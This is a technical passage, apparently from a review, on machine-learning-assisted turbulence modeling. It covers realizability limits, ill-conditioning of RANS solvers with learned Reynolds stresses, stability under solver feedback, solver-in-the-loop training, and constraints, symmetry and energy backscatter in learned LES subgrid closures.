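*Representation of Reynolds Stress Perturbations with Application in Machine-Learning-Assisted Turbulence Modeling* points out that the triangle represents the eigenvalues but not the directions of the principal axes. In simple shear, $b_{12}=-0.15$ and $b_{12}=+0.15$ give the same eigenvalues and therefore the same point in the triangle. With the wrong sign, the stress carries momentum from slow fluid to fast fluid and drains energy from the turbulence instead of supplying it. The triangle doesn't constrain $k$ either, so a stress at the correct point can still have the wrong magnitude.

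The position within the triangle may also be wrong. *A Physics Informed Machine Learning Approach for Reconstructing Reynolds Stress Modeling Discrepancies* (2016) notes that near a wall, standard RANS models typically predict a state close to the isotropic corner, while the true state is near the two-component edge. In planar flows, a linear model's predictions all lie on one straight line from the isotropic corner, because $\lambda_2$ is always zero.

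Realizability also does not resolve conflicts in the training data. The average of two physically possible stresses is always possible, so a closure that averages the conflicting targets −0.10 and −0.20 gives a realizable answer that is wrong for both flows. Chu and Qian (2025) raise a related objection to estimating model error by moving stresses toward the corners of the triangle, because the bounds do not show how probable the permissible states are.

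### Why a learned correction need not obey the bounds

When a closure predicts only a correction $b^\Delta$ to a standard model, as in frozen inversion, the bounds apply to the sum of the linear part and the correction. Suppose the linear part gives $b_{12}=-0.55$ in a strongly sheared region and the true value is −0.15. The right correction is +0.40, and its eigenvalues of ±0.40 would be impossible for a full stress, so penalizing the correction for violating the bounds would push the closure away from the right answer. Conversely, a linear part of −0.20 and a correction of −0.20 each satisfy the bounds, but their sum of −0.40 violates them.

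Eidi and colleagues therefore switched off the penalty when they trained a correction for wind-farm wakes. A closure of this kind can still produce an impossible total stress, so any check has to include the linear part, which changes as the solver updates the velocity. McConkey and colleagues did penalise impossible total stresses during training, but they computed the linear part from the DNS strain rate. The strain rate in the solver is different, so a total stress that was realizable in training may not be realizable there.

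## Why accurate stresses can still give a wrong flow

A closure can predict stresses that are invariant, physically possible and within half a percent of the DNS, but the solver can return a velocity that is wrong by a third. A problem is ill-conditioned if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the solution. The RANS equations become ill-conditioned at high Reynolds number when the solver treats the Reynolds stress as a fixed source term, which is how many learned closures supply it.

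### Small stress errors in a plane channel

Let $h$ be half the height of a plane channel and $y$ the distance from the wall. The driving pressure gradient sets the total shear stress, which falls linearly from the wall to the center. Viscosity and turbulence share it:

$$\nu\frac{dU}{dy}-\overline{u'v'}=u_\tau^2\left(1-\frac yh\right).$$

Divide by $u_\tau^2$ and write $\eta=y/h$, $U^+=U/u_\tau$ and $\theta=-\overline{u'v'}/u_\tau^2$. Then

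$$\frac{dU^+}{d\eta}=Re_\tau\,\big[(1-\eta)-\theta\big],\qquad Re_\tau=\frac{u_\tau h}{\nu}.$$

Away from the wall, the two terms in the bracket are almost equal. The velocity gradient is their small difference, multiplied by the Reynolds number.

Halfway between the wall and the center at $Re_\tau=5{,}200$, the total stress is 0.5. The law of the wall gives a gradient of about 4.9 there, so viscosity carries $4.9/5{,}200\approx0.0009$ and turbulence carries the remaining 0.4991. If a closure overestimates the turbulent stress by 0.3%, it adds 0.0015, which is more than the viscous stress, so the solved velocity gradient has the wrong sign. At $Re_\tau=180$, the viscous part is 0.027, and the same percentage error changes the gradient by only about 5%.

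These errors add up on the way from the wall:

$$\delta U^+(\eta)=-Re_\tau\int_0^\eta\delta\theta\,d\eta'.$$

If the stress is too large by the same fraction $\epsilon$ everywhere, and $\theta\approx1-\eta$, the velocity at the center falls by about $\epsilon Re_\tau/2$. With $\epsilon=0.31\%$ and $Re_\tau=5{,}200$, the drop is 8.1, compared with a center velocity of about 26.

In 2016 Thompson and colleagues inserted shear stresses from published DNS into the mean-flow equation and got inaccurate velocities at high Reynolds number. Wu, Xiao and colleagues repeated the test in *RANS Equations with Explicit Data-Driven Reynolds Stress Closure Can Be Ill-Conditioned* (2018). The last column below gives the velocity error estimated from $\epsilon Re_\tau/2$, as a share of the center velocity.

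| $Re_\tau$ | Average stress error | Average velocity error | Largest velocity error | Estimate at the center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.36% | 0.9% |
| 550 | 0.21% | 1.61% | 2.70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 2.85% | 5.48% | 6% |
| 5,200 | 0.31% | 21.6% | 35.1% | 31% |

The simple formula reproduces the trend, including the small error at $Re_\tau=1{,}000$, where the stress happened to be unusually accurate. The effect is this large because the stress errors have the same sign across the channel, as Thompson and colleagues found, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

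More careful DNS is not a practical solution. *Direct numerical simulation of turbulent channel flow up to $Re_\tau \approx 5200$* (2014), which supplied the data for the highest Reynolds number, estimates the statistical uncertainty of the stresses at below 0.5% near the wall and up to 3% further out. Learned stresses usually have far larger errors. Wu and colleagues cite a 2017 random-forest closure that clearly improved the predicted stresses but gave a velocity no better than that of the original RANS simulation.

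Flow over periodic hills shows the same sensitivity. Wu and colleagues took stresses from three high-fidelity simulations of the same hill flow. The stress profiles were nearly the same, but when the solver used them as fixed sources, one set produced a velocity that differed visibly from the reference across the whole channel.

To measure this sensitivity, they define a local condition number $K(x)$ by

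$$\frac{|\delta U(x)|}{U_\infty}\le K(x)\,\frac{\lVert\nabla\!\cdot\delta\tau\rVert}{\lVert\nabla\!\cdot\tau\rVert},$$

where $U_\infty$ is a typical velocity and the norms cover the whole flow. In the channel, $K$ rises from order 1 at $Re_\tau=180$ to order 100 at 5,200, and it is largest near the center. It is also of order 100 over most of the hill flow. The usual condition number of the solver's matrix misses this trend because it depends on the number of grid cells and not on the Reynolds number. $K$ is an upper bound, so a large value is a warning and doesn't predict the actual error.

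### Treating part of the stress implicitly

The standard remedy lets most of the stress respond to the velocity while the solver is computing it. With $S$ in physical units and $a_{ij}=\tau_{ij}-\tfrac23k\delta_{ij}$, it works as follows:

1. At each point, find the eddy viscosity that fits the stress best, $\nu_t=-(a:S)/(2\,S:S)$.
2. Replace negative values by zero, because a negative viscosity would amplify velocity differences instead of smoothing them.
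3. Compute the remainder that the linear model leaves over, $a^\perp=a+2\nu_tS$.
4. Add $\nu_t$ to the molecular viscosity in the momentum equation, so that the solver finds this part of the stress together with the new velocity. This is the implicit part.
5. Keep only $a^\perp$ as a fixed, or explicit, source.

The momentum equation becomes

$$U_j\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left(\frac P\rho+\frac23k\right)+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left[2(\nu+\nu_t)S_{ij}-a^\perp_{ij}\right].$$

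In the channel, if $r$ is the remaining shear stress, this gives

$$\frac{dU}{dy}=\frac{u_\tau^2(1-y/h)-r}{\nu+\nu_t}.$$

The error in the gradient is now the error in $r$ divided by $\nu+\nu_t$ instead of by $\nu$ alone. At the halfway point for $Re_\tau=5{,}200$, $\nu_t$ is about 530 times $\nu$. The stress error of 0.0015, which previously changed the gradient by 160%, changes it by 0.3% if the error is in $r$.

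With this treatment, Wu and colleagues obtained a velocity within about 0.1% of the DNS at $Re_\tau=5{,}200$, and the average condition number stayed at order 1. Errors also fell noticeably in the square duct. But they computed the eddy viscosity $\nu_t$ from the DNS stress and strain rate, so the test used information about the correct velocity gradient. Implicit treatment prevents the huge error amplification, but a learned closure still has to predict $\nu_t$, and if its value is 10% too high, the velocity gradient in the channel is about 9% too low.

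A purely numerical split doesn't reduce the sensitivity to stress errors either. Suppose the solver adds $2\nu_tS$ computed from the new velocity and subtracts the same term computed from the previous iteration's velocity. The two terms cancel at convergence, so if the learned stress is a fixed field, the final velocity is as sensitive as before, although the iterations may run more smoothly. The sensitivity falls only if the final stress depends on the solved strain rate, for example because the network predicts a coefficient that multiplies it. The closure of Mandler and Weigand works this way, with the baseline SST viscosity as the implicit part. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach for Augmenting Turbulence Models* uses the same idea in a random-forest closure, which learns the linear and nonlinear parts of the stress separately.

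Treating part of the stress implicitly helps less where the stress has little to do with the local strain rate. There $\nu_t$ is small and nearly all of the stress is in the remainder. One can artificially enlarge the implicit part by blending in an eddy-viscosity stress, as developers of older Reynolds-stress models do, but too much blending brings back the errors of the linear model. Wu and colleagues suggest using the condition number to find the smallest blend that keeps the equations well conditioned.

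### Feedback between the closure and the flow

In practice the stress doesn't stay fixed. The closure changes the velocity, the new velocity changes the closure's inputs, and the closure then predicts a different stress. Suppose the solver computes the turbulent stress in the channel from the previous iteration's velocity gradient. If $e_i$ is the error of the gradient after iteration $i$, then

$$\nu\,e_i=-\nu_t\,e_{i-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad e_i=-\frac{\nu_t}{\nu}\,e_{i-1}.$$

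At the halfway point, each iteration multiplies the error by about 530 and flips its sign. Wu and colleagues ran this scheme with the best eddy viscosity from DNS, starting from the exact DNS velocity. The error grew rapidly in the first few iterations, and the simulation diverged.

Implicit treatment removes this loop, but a learned closure has another. Its eddy viscosity depends on the velocity gradient $G=dU/dy$, because $G$ is one of the network's inputs. Holding $k$ and $\omega$ fixed for simplicity, the errors now follow

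$$e_i=-\frac{G}{\nu+\nu_t}\frac{d\nu_t}{dG}\,e_{i-1}\approx-\frac{d\ln\nu_t}{d\ln G}\,e_{i-1}.$$

Errors in the gradient $G$ shrink from one solver iteration to the next if a 1% change in $G$ changes $\nu_t$ by less than 1%, and they grow if it changes $\nu_t$ by more. Smaller solver steps can control the growth if $\nu_t$ rises too steeply with $G$, but not if $\nu_t$ falls so steeply that a larger gradient produces a smaller stress.

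The loop can also carry the closure's inputs outside the training data, even in a flow the closure was trained on. The coefficient network that Dehtyriov and colleagues trained on DNS data alone made the solver diverge in the square duct. It did run on the periodic hills, but its average velocity error there was $15.8\times10^{-3}$, nearly three times that of the same stress model without any learning.

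Melchers, Crommelin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of neural closure models for discretised PDEs*, give a general bound on such growth. Suppose that a learned model predicts the rate of change of the flow to within $\epsilon$ along the true solution. Let $C$ be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a difference between two inputs can grow in the output. After time $t$ the error is at most

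$$\frac{\epsilon}{C}\left(e^{Ct}-1\right).$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $t=5$, the bound is about 1.5 for $C=1$ and 110 for $C=2$. So a somewhat less accurate model can have a smaller bound if its slope is gentler.

They also prove a version for repeated steps, which suits a steady RANS solver better. If each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies existing errors by at most $C$, the total error after $m$ steps is at most $\epsilon(C^m-1)/(C-1)$. For $C<1$ the total never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-C)$, which is $10\epsilon$ for $C=0.9$ and $100\epsilon$ for $C=0.99$, so a solver can converge to a flow that is far from the right one.

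Melchers and colleagues tested their models on two time-dependent equations in one dimension. For Burgers' equation, which produces shock waves, a coarse simulation without a closure had an error of 0.104. A network fitted to rates of change raised the error to 2.67, while the same network fitted to whole solutions lowered it to 0.026. For the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, both kinds of fitting worked well. The researchers could not say which property of an equation determines how well each kind of fitting works.

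Mandler and Weigand cite this work for the claim that errors grow exponentially during a RANS simulation, and faster with more complex models. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments did not include RANS and the theorem gives only an upper limit. That limit depends on the model's slope, which can be gentle even in a complex network.

### Limits on slopes and outputs

The feedback formula is a reason to limit how steeply the network's output can change with its inputs. Mandler and Weigand do this during training by capping the slope at 1.5 for the eddy-viscosity coefficient and at 15 for the correction to the energy equation, with inputs and outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In other versions of the closure, the solver often failed to converge when they loosened such restraints, and the closure lost its advantage over SST when they tightened them, even in the regions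 it was meant to improve.

Limiting the slope of the network alone guarantees little, because $C$ in the theorem applies to the complete equation. The flow equations also contain steep terms, and Melchers and colleagues point out that a quadratic term has no finite Lipschitz constant. In their Burgers test, penalising large network weights improved the bad model, but only by shrinking its output until the results resembled those of the coarse simulation without a closure.

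Limits on the outputs are simpler. Mandler and Weigand restrict the learned eddy-viscosity coefficient to between 0.1 and 0.4; the standard value in their scaling is about 0.18. Dehtyriov and colleagues use a smooth function to keep each of their seven outputs between 0.25 and 1.75 times its default. Such limits keep the eddy viscosity positive and prevent one unusual input from ruining the whole solution. Within the permitted range, the closure can still be wrong, and its outputs can still change too sharply with its inputs.

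### Training with the solver in the loop

Training a closure on stresses alone takes little computation, but the training error does not account for how much the momentum equation amplifies each mistake. Training through the solver removes the mismatch in inputs and penalizes mistakes more when they affect the velocity more. Researchers mainly use three methods to adjust the model's weights in this kind of training.

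**Adjoint methods** compute gradients. Let $\mathcal R(U,w)=0$ stand for all the solver's equations at convergence, with network weights $w$, and let $J$ be the error of the flow. One linear system,

$$\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial U}\right)^{\mathsf T}\lambda=\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial U}\right)^{\mathsf T},\qquad \nabla_wJ=-\lambda^{\mathsf T}\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial w},$$

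gives the gradient for every weight at once. Dehtyriov and colleagues report that solving it takes a quarter to a third as long as computing the flow. The difficulty is in the programming, because they had to derive the adjoint of each implicit solver step by hand and could leave only the rest to automatic differentiation. Their version needed 143 seconds on a grid of 64 by 64 cells and 660 seconds on one with 128 by 128 cells. The finished closure adds about 2% to the cost of a solver iteration.

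More general tools are appearing. *An End-to-End PyTorch Interface for Differentiable PDE Solvers* (2026) connects a compressible RANS solver to PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, so that users can optimise network weights inside the solver. *oRANS* (2025) combines adjoint training with high-fidelity simulations that generate data during the optimisation.

**Ensemble Kalman methods** need no gradients. They start with a group of networks whose weights differ slightly, run a RANS simulation with each, and compare the results with measurements $y$. If $\mathcal H(w_j)$ is the prediction with weights $w_j$, the update is

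$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\mathbf K\,\big[y-\mathcal H(w_j)\big],$$

where the matrix $\mathbf K$ comes from how weights and predictions vary together across the group. The simulations can run in parallel on an unmodified solver, and sparse data such as a few velocities or a total force are enough. *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) first trains the network to reproduce the baseline model exactly, with a coefficient of −0.09 for the linear term and zero for the others. *Toward a unified data-driven turbulence model through multi-objective learning* (2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the baseline coefficients, and reports that this stabilises the learning of nonlinear closures.

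The starting point also matters for adjoint training. When Dehtyriov and colleagues started a tensor-basis network with outputs near zero, the eddy viscosity vanished and the first simulation diverged. Starting from the linear model worked at first, but the optimiser soon moved to weights that made the solver unstable. They conclude that such a network cannot be trained through the solver. The Kalman studies suggest only that it needs a penalty or limit to stay near a stable baseline.

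**Evolutionary methods**, such as the formula search in *Realizability-Constrained Machine Learning for Turbulence Closures in Wake Flows*, also avoid gradients but need thousands of simulations. *CFD-driven symbolic regression of RANS transition models* (2026) instead combines solver-driven training with sparse regression, and notes that surrogates, which are fast approximations of the solver's response, can reduce the computation further.

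With all three methods, the inputs match only on the training flows, and a new flow can still produce unfamiliar ones.

The closure may also learn to cancel the solver's errors. For example, a coarse grid can smear out a shear layer, which acts like extra viscosity. Training through that solver will then favor an eddy viscosity that is too low, because the two errors offset each other. On a finer grid, the smearing disappears but the eddy viscosity is still too low. Melchers and colleagues showed that this kind of learning is possible by training networks solely to correct the error of a coarse grid. How much this affects RANS closures is unclear. A useful check is to run the trained closure on a finer grid and in a different code. If its advantage shrinks, part of that advantage came from cancelling numerical errors.

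*Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) avoids tying the closure to one solver. It uses a physics-informed neural network, which represents the flow itself and includes the violation of the RANS equations in its training error. Simulations therefore don't have to converge with the intermediate closures, and any stability problem appears later, when an engineer puts the finished closure into a solver and needs the simulation to converge.

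### Stability and the number of inputs

Telling two types of flow apart can require a steep response. Suppose that flows A and B need coefficients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at inputs $q_A$ and $q_B$. A network with slope limit $K$ can fit both only if

$$\lVert q_A-q_B\rVert\ge\frac{|g_A-g_B|}{K}.$$

With a limit of 1.5, the network can output coefficients two standard deviations apart only if their inputs are at least 1.33 standard deviations apart. If the inputs are closer, it can't fit both coefficients exactly, however much data it is trained on.

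Adding an input that differs between A and B increases the distance between them and allows a gentler slope. But if the new input depends on the computed flow, it also adds another path for feedback. This would help explain the limit on generality that Mandler and Weigand expect. They note that closures that run many times during a simulation usually have few inputs.

The severity of this trade-off depends on the new input and the form of the closure. Wall distance, for example, depends only on the geometry, so the solver cannot change it. The network of Dehtyriov and colleagues has six inputs, one more than Mandler and Weigand's, and remained stable on both ducts and hills. Its outputs are bounded and affect the stress only through an algebraic model that was already stable with its default constants.

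## Constraints and uncertainty in learned subgrid models for LES

A RANS solver iterates toward one mean flow, whereas an LES closure has to supply a new stress at every time step as the flow changes. The invariance requirements are almost the same as in RANS, but in LES the correct stress depends on the filter, the grid and the numerical scheme. A small error in the energy balance can also make the simulation diverge.

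### A target that depends on the filter and the code

The Reynolds stress has one correct value at each point of a flow. The subgrid stress has a different value for each filter. Suppose one velocity component varies as $u=a\sin(\kappa y)$ and the filter width $\Delta$ is half a wavelength. A box filter, which averages over the width $\Delta$, gives the normal stress

$$\tau=a^2\left[0.297+0.203\cos(2\kappa y)\right].$$

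A sharp cutoff that keeps this wave and removes all shorter ones leaves $u$ unchanged and gives

$$\tau=0.5\,a^2\cos(2\kappa y).$$

The realizability bounds hold for filters that take a weighted average with positive weights, such as the box filter, but not for every filter. The stress is never negative with the box filter but is negative half the time with the cutoff filter.

In most LES codes, the grid and the numerical scheme remove the small scales in place of an explicit filter, and the effective filter is unknown. The scheme also changes the closure's inputs. For a wave four cells long, second-order central differences give 64% of the true gradient, while a spectral method gives all of it.

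In *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models*, Wu and Lele (2025) trained networks with about 24,000 parameters on filtered DNS of channel flow and isotropic turbulence, which has the same statistics in every direction. They then ran the networks in a spectral code, which discards the top third of wavenumbers to avoid numerical errors, and in a code that uses sixth-order compact differences. On box-filtered test data, the networks' scores were within 5% of each other. The table shows how far the energy spectra were from DNS when the networks ran in the solver, measured as a sum of differences in log energy.

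| Filters used in training | Network inputs | Spectral code | Compact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | up to cubic in the velocity gradient | 18.87 | 32.58 |
| Box, with extra normalisation layers in the network | up to cubic | 5.56 | 9.50 |
| Box and a second filter chosen for the code | up to cubic | 4.00 | 11.93 |
| Box | strain and rotation magnitudes only | 4.34 | 7.56 |
| Box and a second filter | strain and rotation magnitudes only | 3.68 | 10.97 |

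With the first network, energy built up at the smallest resolved scales in both codes. Training on a second filter helped a great deal, and so did dropping the quadratic and cubic inputs. Once those inputs were dropped, adding the second filter increased the error in the compact code in all three versions tested. Wu and Lele caution that this error measure is very sensitive to the smallest scales and can penalize harmless damping. Even so, dropping the inputs seems the more dependable remedy. The tests used new codes but no new type of flow, because the training data included both isotropic turbulence and channel flow.

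The shape of the grid cells matters as well. Cells near a wall are often much thinner in one direction, and a single width cannot describe them. Friess, Prakash and Evans (2026), in *Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training*, rescale the velocity gradient $\tilde G$ to what it would be on cubic cells:

$$\tilde G\;\rightarrow\;\tilde GA,\qquad A=\frac{\sqrt3}{\sqrt{\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2+\Delta_3^2}}\operatorname{diag}(\Delta_1,\Delta_2,\Delta_3).$$

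For a cell with sides in the ratio 1:3:3, this multiplies gradients across the thin side by 0.40 and those across the other two sides by 1.19. The closure then needs only one width.

### Energy transfer and backscatter

Multiplying the filtered momentum equation by $\tilde u_i$ gives an equation for the energy of the resolved flow. Averaged over a periodic box, with $F$ for the power supplied by any forcing, it reads

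$$\frac{d}{dt}\left\langle\tfrac12\tilde u_i\tilde u_i\right\rangle=F-2\nu\left\langle\tilde S_{ij}\tilde S_{ij}\right\rangle-\langle\Pi\rangle,\qquad \Pi=-\tau^{\mathrm{sgs}}_{ij}\tilde S_{ij}.$$

The quantity $\Pi$ is the rate at which energy passes from the resolved eddies to those below the filter scale. It is positive on average, because large eddies break up into smaller ones. At many points it is negative, meaning that energy flows from the small eddies back to the resolved ones, which is called backscatter.

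At high Reynolds number, the viscous term is small on an LES grid, so the closure has to remove almost all the energy that the forcing supplies. A modeled stress can be accurate a priori and still fail to remove this energy. Suppose the correlation between $-\tau^{\mathrm{sgs}}$ and $\tilde S$ over the whole flow is 0.3, and a model reproduces all of the stress except the part proportional to $\tilde S$. Its error is 30% and its correlation with the true stress is $\sqrt{1-0.3^2}\approx0.95$, which is excellent by a priori standards. But the model's $\langle\Pi\rangle$ is exactly zero, so energy accumulates at the smallest resolved scales.

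If the closure feeds energy into those scales, the growth can become explosive. Let $e$ be the energy of motion at the grid scale, where velocity gradients are of order $\sqrt e/\Delta$. Learned closures often scale the stress as $\Delta^2|\tilde G|^2$, so the energy they transfer is proportional to $\Delta^2|\tilde G|^3$, or $e^{3/2}/\Delta$. With a positive constant $c$,

$$\frac{de}{dt}=\frac{c\,e^{3/2}}{\Delta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{e(t)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{e_0}}-\frac{ct}{2\Delta}.$$

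The energy becomes infinite at $t=2\Delta/(c\sqrt{e_0})$. Viscous losses grow only linearly with $e$, so they cannot stop the growth once $e$ is large. In a real simulation the flow also carries energy to other scales, which may delay or prevent the blow-up.

### Remedies for instability

**Clipping** sets the modeled stress to zero wherever it would produce backscatter, so the closure can never add energy to the resolved flow. Friess and colleagues call such fixes ad hoc. Backscatter is a real process, and removing it increases the average energy transfer out of the resolved flow. If forward transfer totals 1.3 units and backscatter 0.3, the correct net transfer is 1.0, but the clipped model removes 1.3. This extra damping weakens the small resolved eddies that LES is meant to compute.

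**A dissipation constraint** adds the error in energy transfer to the training objective. Friess and colleagues minimise

$$\tfrac12\left\langle\lVert\tau-\tau_w\rVert^2\right\rangle+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\left\langle\left(\tau:\tilde S-\tau_w:\tilde S\right)^2\right\rangle$$

plus a penalty on large coefficients, where $\tau_w$ is the modeled stress and all quantities are dimensionless. Their closure is a polynomial with at most 23 terms, trained on a single snapshot of isotropic turbulence.

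The effect of $\beta$ differed between flows. In isotropic turbulence, a larger $\beta$ reduced the pile-up of energy at the smallest scales but left too much at intermediate ones. In channel flow, the velocity profile generally improved as $\beta$ increased to 1, but at 1.5 the velocity near the wall was too high. In the Taylor–Green vortex, a smooth pattern of vortices that breaks down into turbulence and then decays, the resolved dissipation was already too low and fell further as $\beta$ increased.

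The version with $\beta=1$ also ran on periodic hills, a type of flow absent from its training data. On the finer grid, the flow reattached 4.6 hill heights downstream, compared with 5.1 in the DNS and 4.5 for the dynamic Smagorinsky model, which adjusts its coefficient to the resolved flow. This transfer is encouraging, although periodic hills are easier for LES than for RANS because LES computes the large separated eddies directly. The test does not isolate the benefit of the constraint, since a tensor-basis network trained without it came closer to the DNS, at 4.8. Wu and Lele also included the error in energy transfer in their training objective, but their box-trained network still removed too little energy.

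**Training with the solver** exposes the closure to its own effect on the flow. The drawbacks are the computation required and, as with RANS, a closure that may depend on the errors of one code. *Toward Discretization-Consistent Closure Schemes for Large Eddy Simulation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this dependence as a goal. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust the closure's parameters in running simulations, and finds different closures for different numerical schemes. Wu and Lele object that such closures are unlikely to transfer directly to another solver.

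**Deriving the target from the discrete equations** makes training and use consistent without running the LES during training. Let the DNS code solve $dU/dt=F_h(U)$ on a fine grid, and let a discrete filter $\Phi$ produce the coarse field $V=\Phi U$. If $F_H$ is the coarse solver, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=F_H(V)+\left[\Phi F_h(U)-F_H(\Phi U)\right].$$

The bracket is the exact correction to the coarse solver, including for the solver's own discretisation error, and can be computed from DNS data. *Discretize first, filter next* (2024) develops this approach and points out that a velocity field that conserves mass on the fine grid generally no longer does so after discrete filtering. Averaging the velocity over the faces of each coarse cell preserves mass conservation, and closures trained with this filter gave stable simulations. However, the learned term is specific to one coarse scheme, so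 changing the scheme requires retraining.

Another option is to apply a known filter explicitly during the LES, so that the solver's filter matches the one used in training. *Neural network-based closure models for large-eddy simulations with explicit filtering* (2024) proposes this to make closures less dependent on the solver. The grid has to be finer than the filter, which requires more computation. The paper also notes that traditional closures perform worse under explicit filtering, and cites channel-flow results for the dynamic Smagorinsky model.

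### Symmetry when the closure sees one point

A cubic grid looks the same only after quarter turns, reflections, or combinations of them, which make 48 operations in total. LES on such a grid therefore keeps only part of the rotational symmetry of the Navier–Stokes equations. Two studies from 2026 tested whether building this symmetry into a closure improves the closure.

Agdestein and Sanderse (2026), in *Approaching the optimal closure*, compared three networks that predict the stress at a point from the velocity gradient at that point. One is an ordinary network with no rotational symmetry. The second is a group-convolutional network, whose weights are tied together so that its output is exactly equivariant under the 48 operations. The third is a tensor-basis network. All three use the form

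$$\tau=\Delta^2|\tilde G|^2\,m\!\left(\tilde G/|\tilde G|\right),$$

so they differ only in the dimensionless function $m$. Agdestein and Sanderse trained each on forced isotropic turbulence at four sizes, from about 120 to 3,000 parameters, with five random starts. They also ran two traditional closures. The dynamic Smagorinsky model only removes energy, while Clark's gradient model estimates the stress as $\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\tilde G\tilde G^{\mathsf T}$.

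The results below are for the largest networks. Only the velocity error comes from running the LES.

| Closure | Stress error | Velocity error in the LES | Median energy transfer (DNS = 1) | Points with backscatter (DNS: 22%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 43% | 0 | 0% |
| Dynamic Smagorinsky | 96% | 39% | 1.51 | 0.04% |
| Clark | 47% | 36% | 0.61 | 25% |
| Ordinary network | 45% | 35% | 1.36 | 10% |
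| Group-convolutional network | 45% | 35% | 1.38 | 10% |
| Tensor-basis network | 44% | 35% | 1.34 | 10% |

Built-in symmetry made almost no difference to accuracy at this network size. The ordinary network still broke the symmetry by about 7%, but averaging its output over all 48 orientations removed that error without noticeably changing its accuracy. Built-in symmetry did help small networks. The two equivariant designs reached their best accuracy with about 120 parameters, while the ordinary network needed roughly 25 times as many. Small versions of the ordinary network also varied much more between random starts. The tensor-basis network ran slightly faster than the ordinary one, and the group-convolutional network took more than three times as long.

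All the closures ran stably on the forced flow, but for only about one turnover of the large eddies. This is a weak test of stability, since even Clark's model passed it despite a visible pile-up of energy.

### Generalizing to other Reynolds numbers

The networks in the table receive no information about viscosity, so they cannot adjust when the Reynolds number changes. Agdestein and Sanderse trained other versions with one extra input, the filter-scale Reynolds number

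$$Re_\Delta=\frac{\Delta^2\lVert\tilde G\rVert}{\nu},$$

where $\lVert\tilde G\rVert$ is the root-mean-square velocity gradient over the whole domain. The training data covered three viscosities, and the tests included a lower one.

Without the new input, the closures removed too much energy at low $Re_\Delta$ and too little at high $Re_\Delta$. Adding the input largely corrected this but hardly changed the stress error. At the highest $Re_\Delta$, the tensor-basis network then removed about 1.5 times as much energy as the reference. Agdestein and Sanderse conclude that the tensor structure of the stress is nearly independent of Reynolds number, but that its calibration depends on it.

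They then ran the same closures on a decaying Taylor–Green vortex, which they had not used in training. With the narrowest filter, the median energy transfer was about twice the reference, and the new input reduced it to between 1.7 and 1.8 times. With the widest filter, the new input raised the transfer from about 1.4 to 1.6 times the reference. This happened because $Re_\Delta$ doesn't indicate whether turbulence is decaying or forced, and less energy lies below the filter in the decaying flow. This is a milder form of the RANS problem in which similar inputs need different outputs. The learned closures remained stable on this flow, while Clark's model diverged at the two wider filters.

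### Symmetry when the closure sees a neighborhood

In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) also tested closures that use the surrounding flow. They trained on DNS of a channel at $Re_\tau=1{,}000$ and averaged the velocity over blocks of 4 by 4 by 4 grid points. Two of their networks use the gradient at a single point. The other two are four-layer convolutional networks, which can use gradients up to four cells away in each direction. In each pair, one network is equivariant under the 24 rotations of a cube, and the other learned from rotated copies of the data.

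They varied the size of all four and compared equivariant and ordinary networks at matched parameter counts. The table lists the correlation between predicted and true stress for representative networks trained near the wall.

| Closure | Parameters | Near the wall, new place and time | Channel center | Near the wall, $Re_\tau=5{,}200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | none | 0.491 | 0.633 | 0.480 |
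| One point, equivariant | 21,445 | 0.517 | 0.638 | 0.506 |
| One point, ordinary | 21,765 | 0.533 | 0.646 | 0.521 |
| Neighborhood, equivariant | 46,872 | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.751 |
| Neighborhood, ordinary | 95,429 | 0.700 | 0.798 | 0.690 |

The one-point networks barely improved on Clark's model, which has no trainable parameters. Using a neighborhood of points helped much more than equivariance did. Among the neighborhood networks, the equivariant one was more accurate in every test and had about half the parameters. Its error was also lower at every amount of training data and fell faster as data were added. Training at the channel center gave the same ranking.

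The networks also learned a little of the symmetry from the turbulence itself, though training on rotated copies always reduced the equivariance error more. When McConkey and colleagues trained ordinary networks without these copies, the error fell as the training set grew. It fell further at the channel center, where the turbulence is closer to isotropic and so contains similar structures in many orientations.

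McConkey and colleagues conclude that equivariance helps more as the closure sees a wider neighborhood. This is plausible, because a function of many gradients is harder to learn and has more orientations to cover. However, they compared only two neighborhood sizes, the two equivariant networks differ in design, and each result comes from a single random start. Above about 600,000 parameters, the ordinary convolutional network was more accurate than its equivariant counterpart. It was also more accurate at equal running time, partly because its software is better optimised.

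All these tests were a priori. The higher Reynolds number was also a mild test near the wall, because the distance from the wall and the filter width were the same in viscous units. The better correlations are a good reason to try neighborhood closures in a solver, but they don't show that the simulations would be stable.

### The ideal closure is an average

The three very different networks of Agdestein and Sanderse all stopped improving at a stress error of about 44%. The reason is that many small-scale flows share the same resolved field, and each has its own subgrid stress. As with the conflicting targets in RANS, the single answer with the smallest mean squared error is the average:

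$$\tau^{\mathrm{ideal}}=\mathbb E\left[\tau^{\mathrm{sgs}}\mid\tilde u\right].$$

Langford and Moser called this the ideal LES closure. For a closure $m$ that knows only the gradient at one point, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\lVert\tau-m(\tilde G)\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert\tau-\mathbb E[\tau\mid\tilde G]\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert\mathbb E[\tau\mid\tilde G]-m(\tilde G)\rVert^2.$$

More training can reduce only the second part. The first is aleatoric uncertainty for this choice of inputs.

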